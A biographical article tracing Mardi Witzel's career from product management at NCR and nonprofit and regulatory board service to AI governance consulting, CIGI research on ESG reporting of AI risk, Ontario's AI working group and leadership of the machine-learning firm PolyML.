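# Mardi Witzel: career from board governance to AI governance consulting

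## Education, management at NCR and service on boards

Mardi Witzel is a Canadian executive who managed products and marketing at the computer maker NCR, served on and chaired boards, and then specialised in AI governance. She is president and chief executive of PolyML, a machine-learning company in Waterloo, Ontario, and sits on its board.

Board oversight is the older of the two kinds of work in Witzel's career. A board sets an organisation's direction, questions its managers and supervises its risks, while the managers run it from day to day. A board member of a children's charity, for example, asks whether the money reaches the children and what the charity would do if its largest donor left, rather than treating children or writing to donors herself.

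AI governance, the newer of the two, is the set of rules, roles, checks and measurements by which an organisation or government directs its use of AI and answers for it. Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to screen loan applications. Someone has to approve the model, test it for bias, monitor it in use and answer to the customers it wrongly turns down. AI governance determines who does each task and by what standard.

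The two meet when a board has to supervise managers who use AI. In *The age of AI* (2025), an issue of the Institute of Corporate Directors' journal, Shauneen Bruder, who chairs the board of the railway company CN, argues that boards will need "broad literacy and adjusted governance and control mechanisms". The law firm McCarthy Tétrault goes further on charities in *Stewardship in the Age of Algorithms*. Canada's proposed federal law on high-impact AI systems lapsed before Parliament passed it, which the firm argues leaves each charity's own board responsible. The gap in the law is real, though an institute for directors and a firm that advises them can both be expected to think boards matter.

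### Education and NCR

Witzel has a degree in political studies from Queen's University and a master's in business administration from Wilfrid Laurier University. PolyML does not give dates for either degree.

She spent her early career at NCR Corporation, an American manufacturer of cash registers, bank machines and computers. According to PolyML, she held divisional management roles there in product management, marketing and program management. Product managers decide what a product should do and for whom, and program managers keep a group of related projects on time and within budget. The Government of Ontario's *Appointee Biographies* gives her title as Director of Product Management & Marketing and her employer as "NCR Corporation, Global Information Solutions". AT&T bought NCR in 1991 and for a time ran it as AT&T Global Information Solutions, until NCR became a separate company again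 in January 1997. Neither biography dates the post, but the employer's name suggests she probably held it at some point between those years.

"Director" in that title is a management rank, and no biography lists her as a member of NCR's board.

The government's biography also lists freelance journalism for The Kitchener Record, a local newspaper. Whether that came before or after NCR is unclear.

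### KidsAbility and the accountants' regulator

The KidsAbility Foundation supports the KidsAbility Centre for Child Development, which provides therapy to children with disabilities and developmental delays. Witzel chaired the foundation's board, but the dates are unclear. *Province appoints members to Muskoka Watershed Advisory Group*, published by the local news site Doppler Online in August 2019, lists her as serving on several of the foundation's committees and does not mention the chair. By April 2025, CPA Ontario described her as a former chair. These details come from biographies a few lines long, none of which mentions anything the board decided while she led it.

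Her seat at Chartered Professional Accountants of Ontario (CPA Ontario), which regulates the province's accountants, is much better documented. According to the Government of Ontario's *Chartered Professional Accountants of Ontario*, the body sets standards of qualification, practice and ethics, licenses public accountants and regulates professional conduct. It may also promote the welfare of the profession, subject to those duties to the public.

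A council governs CPA Ontario, and accountants elect most of its members from among themselves. That is a risk in a body meant to protect the public from bad accountants, so the law reserves four seats for public representatives, who may not belong to CPA Ontario or any other self-regulating accounting body. The Lieutenant Governor in Council, in practice the provincial cabinet, appoints them. They take part in the council's ordinary business, at about four meetings a year plus committees, and are unpaid. CPA Ontario counted 12 elected members in April 2025 and the government's page lists 15, so elected members outnumber public representatives by at least three to one.

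Witzel has held one of the four seats since 29 August 2019, when the cabinet appointed her for three years by the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 1237/2019* (2019). The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 851/2022* (2022) renewed the appointment from 29 August 2022, and the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 1074/2025* (2025) renewed it again for the present term, which runs from 29 August 2025 to 28 August 2028. Some biographies put her in a second term and others in a third because they date from different years.

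The cabinet reappointed Witzel twice, though she could have stayed on the council without renewal until a successor arrived, as any appointee can when a term runs out. Two of her fellow public representatives, Ginny Dybenko and Graham Parsons, were still on the council in April 2025, although the government lists their terms as ending in 2014 and 2016.

Cathy Cobey, one of the council's elected members in April 2025, co-led the accounting firm EY's work on responsible AI and had helped develop its method for auditing AI systems. However, there is no evidence linking Witzel's own interest in AI to the council.

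### The Muskoka Watershed Advisory Group

Outsiders can rarely see what a board member did. The Muskoka group is the exception in this part of Witzel's career, because the order that created it, its report and the list of projects that followed are all public.

A watershed is the area of land that drains to a common outlet. The Muskoka River Watershed, in Ontario's cottage country, covers about 5,100 square kilometres and more than 2,000 lakes, and empties into Georgian Bay. About 61,000 people live there year-round and another 82,000 for part of the year. Thirteen local municipalities lie wholly or partly inside it, and 42 dams and other structures control its water. In August 2018 the province announced $5 million for a Muskoka watershed initiative and offered to match up to $5 million more from other contributors.

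The cabinet created the advisory group on 7 March 2019. The order, published by the Government of Ontario, let the environment minister appoint up to ten unpaid members for no more than three years, choose the chair and write the terms of reference. The group had no budget or decision-making power. It answered to the minister, and the ministry owned whatever it produced.

Floods struck Muskoka in the spring of 2019. On 7 August the minister, Jeff Yurek, introduced the group's nine members, with Witzel as chair. Doppler Online's list includes an engineer who assesses dams (Chris Cragg), an ecologist (Kevin Trimble), a lake scientist (Norman Yan) and an agrologist who ran a neighbouring environmental association (Julie Cayley). Don Smith, a district councillor and magazine publisher, became vice-chair. John Beaucage, of Wasauksing First Nation, chaired a First Nations housing fund; John Miller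 ran the local steamship museum; and Patricia Arney belonged to the Muskoka Watershed Council, a local environmental body, and the chamber of commerce. Witzel, whose entry contained nothing about water or ecology, chaired the group as a generalist.

The mandate had four parts: to advise on priority areas, issues and projects, help find other funding, join in public and Indigenous engagement when the minister asked, and bring local views to the group's meetings. *Report of the Muskoka Watershed Advisory Group* (Witzel, Smith and colleagues, 2020) dealt with the first and last parts.

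The members began by meeting more than 60 organisations between October 2019 and April 2020. They invited the district and all thirteen municipalities to a session in November, and the district and seven municipalities attended. Over 100 people came to an open meeting in January. The group had to cancel a March session with First Nations because of the pandemic, and instead held teleconferences with First Nations and Métis representatives in April. One member logged the submissions in a spreadsheet.

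This produced more than 200 raw issues. An issue counted only if it posed a known, suspected or prospective threat to the health or management of the watershed. Many submissions were proposed solutions, which the group separated from the problems. It also separated symptoms, such as erosion, from underlying causes, such as climate change and land use. A working group built a screening tool with environmental, economic and social measures, but the nine members ranked the issues by discussion. The ranking is their informed, considered judgement and cannot be reproduced from the data.

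The top issues were flooding, erosion, threats to water quality and habitat, fragmented governance and inconsistent land use policy. The group made 19 recommendations based on these issues. It gave the most weight to integrated watershed management, which means planning for the whole drainage area across municipal boundaries, with shared data on how a change in one place affects the others. Witzel argued for this approach in Muskoka411's *Stakeholders Anxiously Await Answers About The Future Of Muskoka Watershed Management*: "nature doesn't observe municipal boundaries." The group called flood mitigation the most pressing need and proposed eleven further projects on specific problems.

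The question was somewhat less open when the group started than its outreach suggests. The terms of reference already mentioned a more comprehensive approach to watershed management, and Witzel endorsed one in her statement on appointment, printed in Water Canada's *Ontario Names Members of Muskoka Watershed Advisory Group*. The report's argument for integrated management also draws on a white paper from the Muskoka Watershed Council, which three of the nine members, Trimble, Yan and Arney, helped write. Trimble chaired the council, which the report named as a possible leader for the new approach. The report also recommended funding a forest programme run by the Friends of the Muskoka Watershed, which Yan chaired. In a small region, people who know the lakes tend to run the lake organisations, and both affiliations were public when the minister made the appointments, but they are still relevant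 when weighing the group's advice.

Witzel sent the *2020 Report of the Muskoka Watershed Advisory Group* to the minister on 29 June 2020. In her covering letter, she told him of the strong public interest in reading it and encouraged a timely release (Witzel, 2020). The province published it in October. She told Muskoka411 that what came next was "entirely in the hands of the minister".

In April 2021 the province announced more than $4.25 million for 16 projects. According to the Government of Ontario's *The Muskoka River Watershed*, these were chosen after a review of the group's advice. The two lists match closely in some places and not at all in others.

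| The group's recommendation (number) | Projects with provincial money in April 2021 |
|---|---|
| Community round table, public communications plan, technical task forces (1–2) | All three |
| Watershed health indicators, computer model of the watershed, land use policy review (3–5) | All three |
| Flood work: dam operations, structural options, floodplain maps (8) | Five projects |
| Broad water quality programme (9) | Water quality indicators only |
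| Inventory of natural capital, such as forests and wetlands (10) | Inventory |
| Dredging of the river delta (11) | A study of siltation |
| Shoreline erosion survey and public access study (12, 19) | Both |
| Road salt, calcium loss in forests, algal blooms, septic systems, forest restoration, wetlands (13–18) | None |

The province paid almost entirely for studies, maps and consultation. It left out most of the work that would have physically changed the water or land, and it reduced the dredging project to a study. It also didn't fund a separate study of who should govern the watershed in the long run, which the group had meant the round table to be a step towards. The list was not final, as about $750,000 remained according to Doppler Online's *Province confirms funding of $4.25 million to protect Muskoka River Watershed*.

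The group had recommended a review of dam operations in time for the spring 2021 flood season, but the money came only that April. The District of Muskoka, which led 12 of the 16 projects, was still choosing consultants for the review months later and expected results by the end of summer 2022. According to the district's *Making Waves*, the 12 projects were to supply the evidence for a future integrated plan, and by June 2022 the district was consulting residents through the new round table. The group deserves credit for much of this agenda, though the case is weaker for the floodplain maps, since the district had finished a first round of them before the report came out.

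### Is this a corporate governance background?

Little of the work described so far is corporate governance in the usual sense, which is the system by which a company's directors supervise its managers on behalf of the shareholders.

NCR is a corporation, but Witzel worked there in management, among the people a board supervises. She gained board oversight experience at the KidsAbility Foundation, a charity without shareholders. CPA Ontario's council also oversees an organisation, but its main job is to regulate a profession for the public. The Muskoka group gathered evidence and advised a minister, who made the decisions, so it had no oversight role. Her strongest link to corporate governance is the Institute of Corporate Directors' ICD.D designation, which CPA Ontario lists with her name and which is evidence of training in the subject.

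Her recent biographies no longer specify that her 20 years of board governance were in the not-for-profit sector. One from 2023 listed 20 years of "not-for-profit board governance", which correctly identifies the kind of board. CPA Ontario's version of April 2025 had "20 years' experience in board governance", and PolyML now lists "20 years of board and strategic direction and governance". Her governance roles have firm dates only from August 2019, so most of the 20 years rests on the KidsAbility work, for which no source gives a start date, and on any boards the biographies leave out.

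"Board governance" is the better label because the only company board Witzel is known to sit on is PolyML's, where she is also the chief executive the board supervises.

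## AI governance consulting at NuEnergy.ai and research for CIGI

Witzel was writing about AI governance by August 2022, when the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Waterloo think tank, published her article on Canada's proposed AI law. It is unclear how long she had worked in the field by then or why she entered it. She is not known to have explained the move in an interview, and her biographies list AI governance as an area of expertise but don't include how she came to it.

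Witzel's long board experience may have led to her work with NuEnergy.ai. The firm sells AI governance to company directors as well as technical staff, so that experience would be useful there. This is only a guess based on how well her background fits the business.

### NuEnergy.ai

NuEnergy.ai is an Ottawa company, launched around 2018, that sells training, consulting and software for AI governance. Witzel has had three titles there. CIGI's *AI-Related Risk* (2023), which she co-wrote, lists her as an associate in August 2023. The Ontario government's biography lists her as a member of the global faculty, and PolyML lists her as a former vice-president. Only the associate title is dated, so she may have risen from associate to vice-president or held two of the titles at once.

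Her titles also don't show whether she was an employee. Consultancies often use "associate" for an outside specialist, whereas a vice-president is normally a manager. "Faculty" appears to be the company's word for its experts rather than a university post. Ivey Business School's *Niraj Bhargava* describes NuEnergy.ai's co-founder and chief executive as its "lead faculty".

Bhargava described the company's method in IT World Canada's *AI governance firm meets criteria to sell its services to the Government*. NuEnergy.ai first studies what kind of organisation the client is, how much its people know about AI, what they use AI for and how far along each use is. It then builds a governance framework, which contains the questions the client should ask about its AI and the limits the client sets. A technology company needs different questions and limits from a bank or a health care organisation.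 Finally, NuEnergy.ai monitors the AI and its risks.

If a bank screens loan applications with a machine-learning model, NuEnergy.ai would first find out whether the bank is still training the model or already using it to turn down customers. The framework might then set a limit on the difference in approval rates between men and women, and name the person who must investigate if the difference exceeds it. Monitoring would show when that happened.

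The monitoring tool is the Machine Trust Platform, cloud software that measures an AI system's privacy, ethics, transparency and bias. It also guards against drift, when a system starts to perform differently or less well than its makers intended, often because the world has changed since they collected its data. For instance, a loan model trained on years of low interest rates may misjudge borrowers once rates rise. The platform can also check a system against outside standards such as the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that Canada's federal government requires for its automated decisions. The answers place a system at one of four impact levels, which determines how much peer review, explanation and human involvement it needs.

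IT World Canada also covered the company's offering for boards, which shows the results on dashboards for directors and risk committees. Bhargava argued that boards should handle AI much as they handle cyber risk. He was particularly worried about tools that look harmless, such as résumé-screening software, because leaders are unlikely to govern AI they have barely noticed.

A dashboard helps a director who would never read a model's test results, but she still relies on whoever chose the measures. Drift and gaps in approval rates are fairly easy to measure, while a score for "ethics" depends much more on what someone decided to count.

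Several early customers were federal. In 2021, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police agreed to pilot the platform through Innovative Solutions Canada, a programme in which the government acts as a first customer for new Canadian products. This was the platform's first official deployment, according to Communitech, an organisation that supports technology companies in Waterloo Region. The second was at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, and Communitech reported that Public Services and Procurement Canada followed in 2022. After this testing, NuEnergy.ai qualified for a three-year arrangement that let departments buy from it directly.

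Coverage of these projects quotes Bhargava and, in one case, faculty member Christian Siregar. It never mentions Witzel, so there is no basis for crediting her with the police pilot or any other client work.

### CIGI and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

CIGI's *Centre for International Governance Innovation* describes the organization as an independent, non-partisan think tank founded in 2001. Its supporters have included the federal and Ontario governments and its founder, Jim Balsillie. Besides its staff and fellows, CIGI draws on "a network of global experts and contributors", according to Research Impact Canada's *Centre for International Governance Innovation*. Contributors write for CIGI without holding a post there.

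Witzel belongs in that group. She wrote another CIGI paper with James Hinton and Joanna Wajda. CIGI's *About the Authors* lists Hinton as a senior fellow and Wajda as a former research associate, but Witzel's entry mentions only NuEnergy.ai, PolyML and her board experience. CIGI also notes in its papers that the opinions are the authors' own.

Her 2022 article, *A few questions about Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, appeared on 11 August, about two months after the government introduced the bill. The act would have required companies to determine whether their AI systems were "high impact", a term to be defined in later regulations. Companies with such systems would have had to assess the risks, reduce bias, monitor the systems and keep records.

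An AI and Data Commissioner was to help enforce all this, but the industry minister would have appointed the commissioner and decided which powers to delegate. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) cites Witzel's article and a submission by other researchers on how little independence this left the commissioner. The minister's department was also responsible for promoting the AI industry, which created a conflict of interest.

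The citation shows that researchers used her article, though only for this one point. The commissioner's independence was never tested in practice, because the bill died on 6 January 2025 when the government prorogued Parliament, ending the session. Brandusescu and Sieber blame the bill's design and the lack of consultation for the delays that left it vulnerable to prorogation. The government held no public consultation before introducing the bill. Of the more than 300 invitation-only meetings that followed, nine were with civil society.

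NuEnergy.ai had interests on both sides of this debate. The industry department was a customer by 2022, and Siregar said that organisations buying AI would need governance frameworks and monitoring once the act came into force. It is unclear whether Witzel was already with the firm when she wrote the article.

### The case for reporting AI risk through ESG

Witzel's fullest work on AI governance is CIGI Paper No. 279, which she wrote with Bhargava and which was published on 21 August 2023. Witzel and Bhargava proposed that companies report the risks of their AI the way they report on climate or workplace safety.

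ESG stands for environmental, social and governance factors, which a company manages and reports alongside its financial accounts. Energy use is an environmental factor, customer privacy is a social one, and business ethics is a governance one. More than 90 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, already publish ESG reports, according to a survey that Witzel and Bhargava cite, though the quality varies considerably.

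The paper deals only with financial materiality, meaning whether a risk matters enough to a company's finances that investors should know about it. Witzel and Bhargava use the accounting definition, under which information is material if omitting, obscuring or misstating it might reasonably change investors' decisions. If a retailer's scheduling software gives staff exhausting shifts, they suffer from the first week, but the problem becomes financially material only once it threatens to raise the retailer's costs or reduce its value, perhaps through resignations or a lawsuit. "Double materiality" is the term for reporting that also covers a company's effects on society and the environment.

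Witzel and Bhargava begin with the growth of intangible assets, such as intellectual property and reputation. These made up 17 per cent of the market value of S&P 500 companies in 1975 and 84 per cent in 2015, according to a study by the advisory firm Ocean Tomo. Witzel and Bhargava count AI among these assets. Conventional accounts cover such assets poorly, whereas ESG reports are more forward-looking and include risks that have not yet caused losses, such as a biased model that may do so years later.

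Witzel and Bhargava also had a practical reason for wanting sustainability standards to cover AI. By 2023 many organisations had published principles for ethical AI, but few had turned them into procedures, measurements and named responsibilities. Sustainability reporting had faced the same problem and was further ahead. In November 2021 the IFRS Foundation, which oversees accounting standards used in more than 140 countries, announced an International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) to write a single global set of sustainability standards. If those standards included AI, companies would have a common format to follow, and Witzel and Bhargava hoped that chief financial officers would answer for the systems behind the reporting.

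Witzel and Bhargava give weaker evidence that investors need this information. Their main example is Google, whose shares fell 9 per cent in one day in February 2023, a loss of about US$100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error. But Google was promoting the AI itself, and the error was public. A bank whose loan model is slightly unfair might lose nothing for years. Witzel and Bhargava acknowledge that Google is an isolated example. They expect AI risk to be material only above some threshold, which they leave for others to set.

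### What makes AI risk different

Witzel and Bhargava name four features that set AI risk apart once an organisation puts the technology to use:

- **Speed and scale.** A prejudiced loan officer can turn down only so many people in a day, while a model with the same fault can turn down thousands.
- **AI empowerment.** AI gives power to the people who have access to it, and because its results rest on data, it encourages them to automate more decisions.
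- **Life cycle.** The risks change as a system moves from data collection through design to daily use, and drift continues after that.
- **Ethics.** People expect AI to be fair, explainable, secure and respectful of privacy, with someone clearly accountable for it, and these demands reach staff well beyond the technical team.

The life cycle is the most convincing of these. Payroll software also works at speed and scale, and a spreadsheet also gives power to whoever controls it. But payroll software usually goes wrong for foreseeable reasons, such as a new tax rule, while a machine-learning model can get worse without anyone touching it because its customers have changed. A board that approves a model once and never reviews it again has therefore not supervised it. Witzel and Bhargava seem to agree, writing that this changeability is what really distinguishes machine-learning risk.

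Their analysis covers only fairly narrow tools that describe, predict or recommend. It does not separately address AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, which companies have since begun to use.

### A software company's report

The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) wrote separate reporting standards for 77 industries because industries such as mining and banking face different risks. The ISSB was taking over this work. To see how well the standards covered AI, Witzel and Bhargava examined the one for software and IT services, the industry they thought overlapped most with AI.

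A company following that standard reports how many users had their information used for secondary purposes, how much money it lost in legal proceedings over privacy, how often law enforcement requested user data and how many data breaches it had. It also describes its policies on privacy and security.

The company could sell a résumé-screening tool that marks down qualified older applicants and still report a perfect year on all these measures, if nobody had stolen any data and the police had not requested any. The standard covers diversity and inclusion only among the company's own employees.

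Witzel and Bhargava would add questions about the data, the model and the results. To answer their sample questions, the company would explain which training data it chose and why, how people checked the model, and how far it can account for the model's decisions. It would also disclose whether any customer had broken the law or faced a lawsuit because of the product. An employer that bought the tool would answer different questions, such as where it uses machine learning and how it monitors drift.

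They considered whether such questions belong only in certain industries. Even a manufacturer may use AI to screen résumés and keep workers safe, as well as to run its robots. They therefore favoured AI topics that apply across industries, and left open whether specialist AI developers should count as a separate industry.

### The proposed disclosures

The paper ends with eight recommendations to the ISSB. It recommends that the ISSB include AI in its global standards, consult on a definition of AI and combine general disclosures with industry-specific ones. Each company would start with a statement of context, saying whether it develops, buys or hosts AI, and whether it does so for its own use or for others. Light users could cover AI with their other sustainability risks, while heavy users and those with high-risk systems would report on it separately.

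The general disclosures follow the four headings of a draft standard that the ISSB released in March 2022. Witzel and Bhargava suggest questions under each heading.

| Heading in the ISSB's draft | What a company might disclose about its AI |
|---|---|
| Governance | Which body oversees AI risk, and how it passes responsibility down to individual projects |
| Strategy | How AI could affect the business model, cash flow and cost of capital in the short, medium and long term |
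| Risk management | How the company identifies, ranks and monitors AI risks, and how far this is part of its wider risk management |
| Metrics and targets | Measures of performance, fairness, explainability and security, how the company defined them and whether a third party validated them |

The paper is more an agenda for the ISSB than a draft standard. Five of the eight recommendations are only that the ISSB consider or evaluate something. The paper also does not specify which measure of fairness a company should use, so two companies could both report on fairness in ways that are impossible to compare, which would defeat much of the purpose of a common standard. The ISSB is not known to have acted on the recommendations.

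### Other approaches, and the authors' interests

In *AI human impact* (2023), James Brusseau also found existing ESG ratings inadequate for AI. According to Witzel and Bhargava, he proposed a new model based on widely shared principles of AI ethics instead of adapting an ESG framework. Henrik Skaug Sætra's protocol stays closer to ESG and sorts AI's effects into three scopes by where in the supply chain people experience them.

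The choice between adapting ESG and starting again depends largely on whom the reporting is for. Adapting ESG is easier in that thousands of companies already report this way and investors already read the results. But it brings in the test of financial materiality. If the older applicants never learn why the résumé tool rejected them, they are unlikely to sue, and the software company may have no financially material risk to disclose. Under a model that starts from fairness, the harm would count anyway. Witzel and Bhargava accept that there is a case for wider disclosure but defend financial materiality as the place to start. That is reasonable for investors, but it gives the rejected applicants little protection.

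Later research has used the ESG headings more broadly. In *AI and ESG*, Oehmichen, Geist and Weck (2025) weigh the benefits of AI, such as drug development and disaster management, against harms including lost jobs and energy use. They write for regulators and individuals as well as business leaders. Their work supports using ESG to sort AI's effects, a more modest claim than saying that ESG reporting would make companies govern AI better.

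Witzel and Bhargava, who wrote the CIGI paper, were both affiliated with NuEnergy.ai, a firm that sold AI governance services. Their biographies in the paper disclose this, and Bhargava's names the firm's Machine Trust Platform. The recommendations do not mention the platform, but a global standard under which companies measured fairness and drift and disclosed whether a third party had validated the figures would have brought NuEnergy.ai business. Readers can judge most of the argument on its merits. The claim that companies have principles but lack practical tools needs more caution, because the firm also used it to sell its services.

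## Advice to the Ontario government and leadership of PolyML

Witzel has also advised the Ontario government on its own use of AI and run a company that makes machine-learning software. The two roles overlapped for a time, and both involve the problem of computer systems whose results are hard to explain.

### The AI Expert Working Group

Ontario's AI Expert Working Group advises the province on using AI responsibly in the public sector and on its Trustworthy AI Framework, which sets out policies and guidance for the government's own AI. *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* lists nine members of the group. The chair is Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law and policy at the University of Ottawa and co-edited a book on AI and the law in Canada.

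Four other members are professors. Jason Millar studies the ethics of robotics and AI, Rozita Dara studies data and privacy governance, and Tesh Dagne studies the regulation of AI. James Hinton is an intellectual property lawyer and an assistant professor at Western University, and he wrote a CIGI paper with Witzel. Alan Veerman is a senior executive at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute, and spent more than 14 years in the province's central agencies. Keith Jansa heads the Digital Governance Council, and Tim Dutton works for a surgical technology company.

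Witzel's entry describes her as chief operating officer and a director of PolyML, and as a member of NuEnergy.ai's faculty. She therefore knew the business side of AI, but both companies could gain from rules that pushed public bodies to use AI they could explain and monitor. The province disclosed both affiliations, and a government that wants advice from industry can hardly avoid such commercial interests.

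The province doesn't give dates for her membership, but her entry mentions her second term on CPA Ontario's council, which ran from August 2022 to August 2025. An earlier version of *Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* has the same entry but describes the framework as still in development and doesn't mention the directive that took effect in December 2024. Witzel had therefore probably joined by then.

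She has probably since left. PolyML describes her as a former member in a biography that also mentions her third term at CPA Ontario, which began in August 2025. The province still lists her, but with her old job title and previous CPA Ontario term, so its list looks out of date.

### The framework and the directive

The province asked the public for ideas about the framework in May and June 2021. It settled on three priorities: no AI in secret, AI that people can trust, and AI that serves everyone in Ontario.

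The third of these has become weaker. The province first guaranteed processes "to challenge decisions made with the use of AI", but now promises processes "to learn more about" them. Someone who loses a benefit would presumably want to know how a computer was involved, but getting the benefit back would probably matter more to them.

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* made the priorities mandatory from 1 December 2024. It binds all ministries and provincial agencies, and covers AI that they build, buy or use through publicly available tools. Exemptions are allowed only in exceptional circumstances and need approval from the Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers.

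Risk management under the directive has five steps. Suppose a ministry wants a model to flag applications for income support that may not qualify.

| Step | What the ministry might do |
|---|---|
| State the objective and context | Record that staff take weeks to check applications, and decide whether AI is justified or a simpler form would do |
| Identify risks | Note that the model may wrongly flag people with irregular incomes |
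| Assess risks | Rate the risk as high, since a mistake could leave a family without money |
| Plan and take action | Have a caseworker review every flagged application |
| Report and monitor | Track how often the model is wrong, and tighten the controls if it gets worse |

The caseworker is a safeguard only if she is willing to overrule the model. The directive warns of automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it.

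Ministries must also report their AI uses and the risks of those uses every year to the ministry in charge of the directive, and help it publish a list of them. If people deal directly with AI, such as a chatbot, or if AI is involved in a decision about them, the ministry must disclose this and give them a way to ask about it. This doesn't create a new right of appeal, but existing ones still apply. Agencies have similar duties, but set their own approval process and report to the ministry that oversees them.

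The province has since produced an inventory of AI tools used in the public service, according to the Government of Ontario's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*. Officials must review the directive at least every two years, so the first review is due around December 2026.

Hospitals, schools and universities are mostly outside the directive. A 2024 law, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, lets the province extend AI rules to them. Under the Act, public bodies named in regulations would have to inform the public about their AI, set up an accountability framework and manage the risks. Those regulations were still unfinished in January 2026, when the province's privacy and human rights commissioners issued their own principles. In Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for ‘responsible’ use of artificial intelligence*, the privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim,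 described the existing framework as only "high-level principles". The directive is more specific than that, with duties on risk and reporting, but she was right that much of the public sector still lacked binding rules.

No evidence links Witzel to any particular clause of the directive. The Muskoka group published its recommendations, so readers can compare them with what the province funded, but the working group is not known to have published its advice. Membership alone doesn't show what a member proposed or whether the government listened.

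### From director to chief executive of PolyML

PolyML, short for Polyalgorithm Machine Learning, was operating by 2018. Its chair and chief scientist, the computer scientist Gaston Gonnet, co-founded the information-management company OpenText and the company behind the mathematics software Maple. In 1984 he led the University of Waterloo project that produced the first searchable electronic edition of the Oxford English Dictionary. Tim Snider, PolyML's chief technology officer, also worked on that project.

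Witzel was on PolyML's board by August 2023, when CIGI published her paper on AI risk. She then became chief operating officer, probably before December 2024. She was chief executive by July 2025 and is now also president. PolyML is not known to have announced either appointment, so the exact dates and reasons are unclear.

It is also unclear whether Witzel helped found the company. An undated PolyML page lists her as "CEO and Co-Founder" and Joseph Lafleur, who has a background in finance, as president and co-founder. But PolyML's July 2025 announcement of a new director credits the founding to Gonnet and "a team of leading computer scientists", which would not describe Witzel or Lafleur. The company's board biographies call Snider, but not Witzel, a co-founder.

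The July 2025 account is more likely to be right about who created the technology. Gonnet has been chief scientist since 2018, while Witzel's first dated link to the company is from 2023. She may have joined the business side much earlier, or PolyML may have used "co-founder" loosely for people who helped turn the research into a business. Describing her as "chief executive" is safer than calling her a "co-founder".

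### What PolyML sells

PolyML's main product is a software suite called Fiins AI. The name is apparently short for "Feature Importance Insights", the term MarketBeat used in its coverage of a customer's investor call in March 2026. A feature is a piece of information that a model can use, such as a borrower's income or a machine's temperature.

Some datasets have hundreds of thousands of features. Fiins AI is designed to find the few that matter most for a given outcome, so the client can build a model from those alone. PolyML calls the result a "Minimal Model".

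The aim is an interpretable model, one whose steps from data to result a person can inspect and follow. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on four features, including income and missed payments, and each adds or subtracts points. A loan officer can see exactly which features led to a rejection and check whether the information was correct. If the model instead combines thousands of features in millions of calculations, she may see little more than the final score. Other software can estimate which features mattered, but its explanation usually only approximates what the model did.

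Banks and health care organisations have reasons to want the simpler kind of model. PolyML mentions checks for bias, laws that give people a right to an explanation, and monitoring by the people who use the model. A bank may have to show a regulator that it treats applicants fairly and tell a customer why it turned her down. Ontario's directive includes a similar concern about government, that mistakes are harder to find and decisions harder to dispute when officials can't tell how a system reached its answer.

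However, using few features does not make a model fair. A bank can leave out ethnicity and still discriminate if it uses postal codes, because where people live may reveal their ethnicity. PolyML lists "proxy analysis" among its tools, which may be meant for this problem, but it doesn't explain how the tool works.

Dropping features can also throw away useful information. PolyML describes its models as "highly accurate" and fully interpretable, but does not support this with published comparisons against conventional models. Its method is proprietary, so the claim is hard for outsiders to check.

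The suite also has a tool for predicting very rare events, such as earthquakes and rare diseases, which are hard to predict because there are few examples to learn from. If a machine fails on one shift in 10,000, a model that never predicts a failure will be right 99.99 per cent of the time but will miss every failure.

PolyML's most ambitious claim is that Fiins AI can identify causes directly from data. If a machine vibrates more before it breaks down, the vibration may be damaging it, or a worn part may be causing both. Data often can't separate these explanations without further assumptions or an experiment, so this claim needs more evidence than the others.

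### Interpretable models in a factory

PolyML's best-documented customer is Martinrea, a Canadian car-parts manufacturer with 57 locations in ten countries. Martinrea uses Fiins AI in adaptive welding software, which adjusts the welding as conditions change, and to monitor the health of the presses that shape metal into parts.

A press that breaks down without warning can stop a production line. If a model predicts a failure from a few readings, such as vibration and oil temperature, an engineer can see which reading triggered the warning and inspect the related part first. She can also spot a false alarm caused by a broken sensor. With only a risk score, she would have to choose between stopping the line and ignoring the warning.

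Researchers outside PolyML also see value in interpretable models. *Interpretable AI in predictive maintenance*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists engineers' trust in the model as one of the aims. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States built a model that can assess the quality of a manufactured material without destroying samples. They chose not to use a "black box" so that they could understand why their analysis gave the results it did (PNNL, 2026). This work supports the case for interpretable models in factories, though it doesn't test PolyML's software.

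Martinrea says Fiins AI has significantly improved weld quality, efficiency and energy use, and substantially reduced unplanned downtime. It gave no figures for these claims when it announced its investment in PolyML.

PolyML's share of any improvement is also uncertain. In the August *Earnings call transcript* (2025), Martinrea said it had developed its machine learning in-house and had installed the welding software on several lines in a pilot plant. Five months later, it called Fiins AI the "core intelligence" of its welding software. Both descriptions could be true if Martinrea's engineers built the software around PolyML's technology.

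### A first independent director

In July 2025 PolyML appointed Chameli Naraine as its first independent director. An independent director doesn't work for the company or have other close ties to it, which makes it easier to challenge the managers. From 2010 to 2024 Naraine was president and chief executive of Symcor, which handles business processes for banks and other large companies.

Besides Naraine, PolyML's board page lists three directors, Gonnet, Snider and Witzel, who all also work for the company. Before Naraine joined, the managers were largely supervising themselves. This is common in young technology companies, but it is weak oversight. Having Naraine on the board helps, although as the only outsider she can't outvote the other three.

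Witzel was chief executive when Naraine was appointed, and bringing in an outsider fits Witzel's governance background. But there is no account of who proposed Naraine, and shareholders and existing directors usually choose new directors. Naraine's experience also had a commercial use, since PolyML was trying to sell to financial institutions.

### Martinrea's investment

On 15 January 2026 Martinrea announced that it had bought 10 per cent of PolyML for $1.5 million. It expected to raise its total investment to $3.0 million and its stake to 20 per cent over the next two years if certain conditions were met. Neither company specified the conditions.

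The price implies a value of about $15 million for PolyML, but this is only a rough guide because Martinrea also gained exclusive rights to some of the technology. The investment was small for Martinrea, which had sales of $4.8 billion in 2025 (Martinrea, 2026), but probably substantial for PolyML, whose team page lists only five people.

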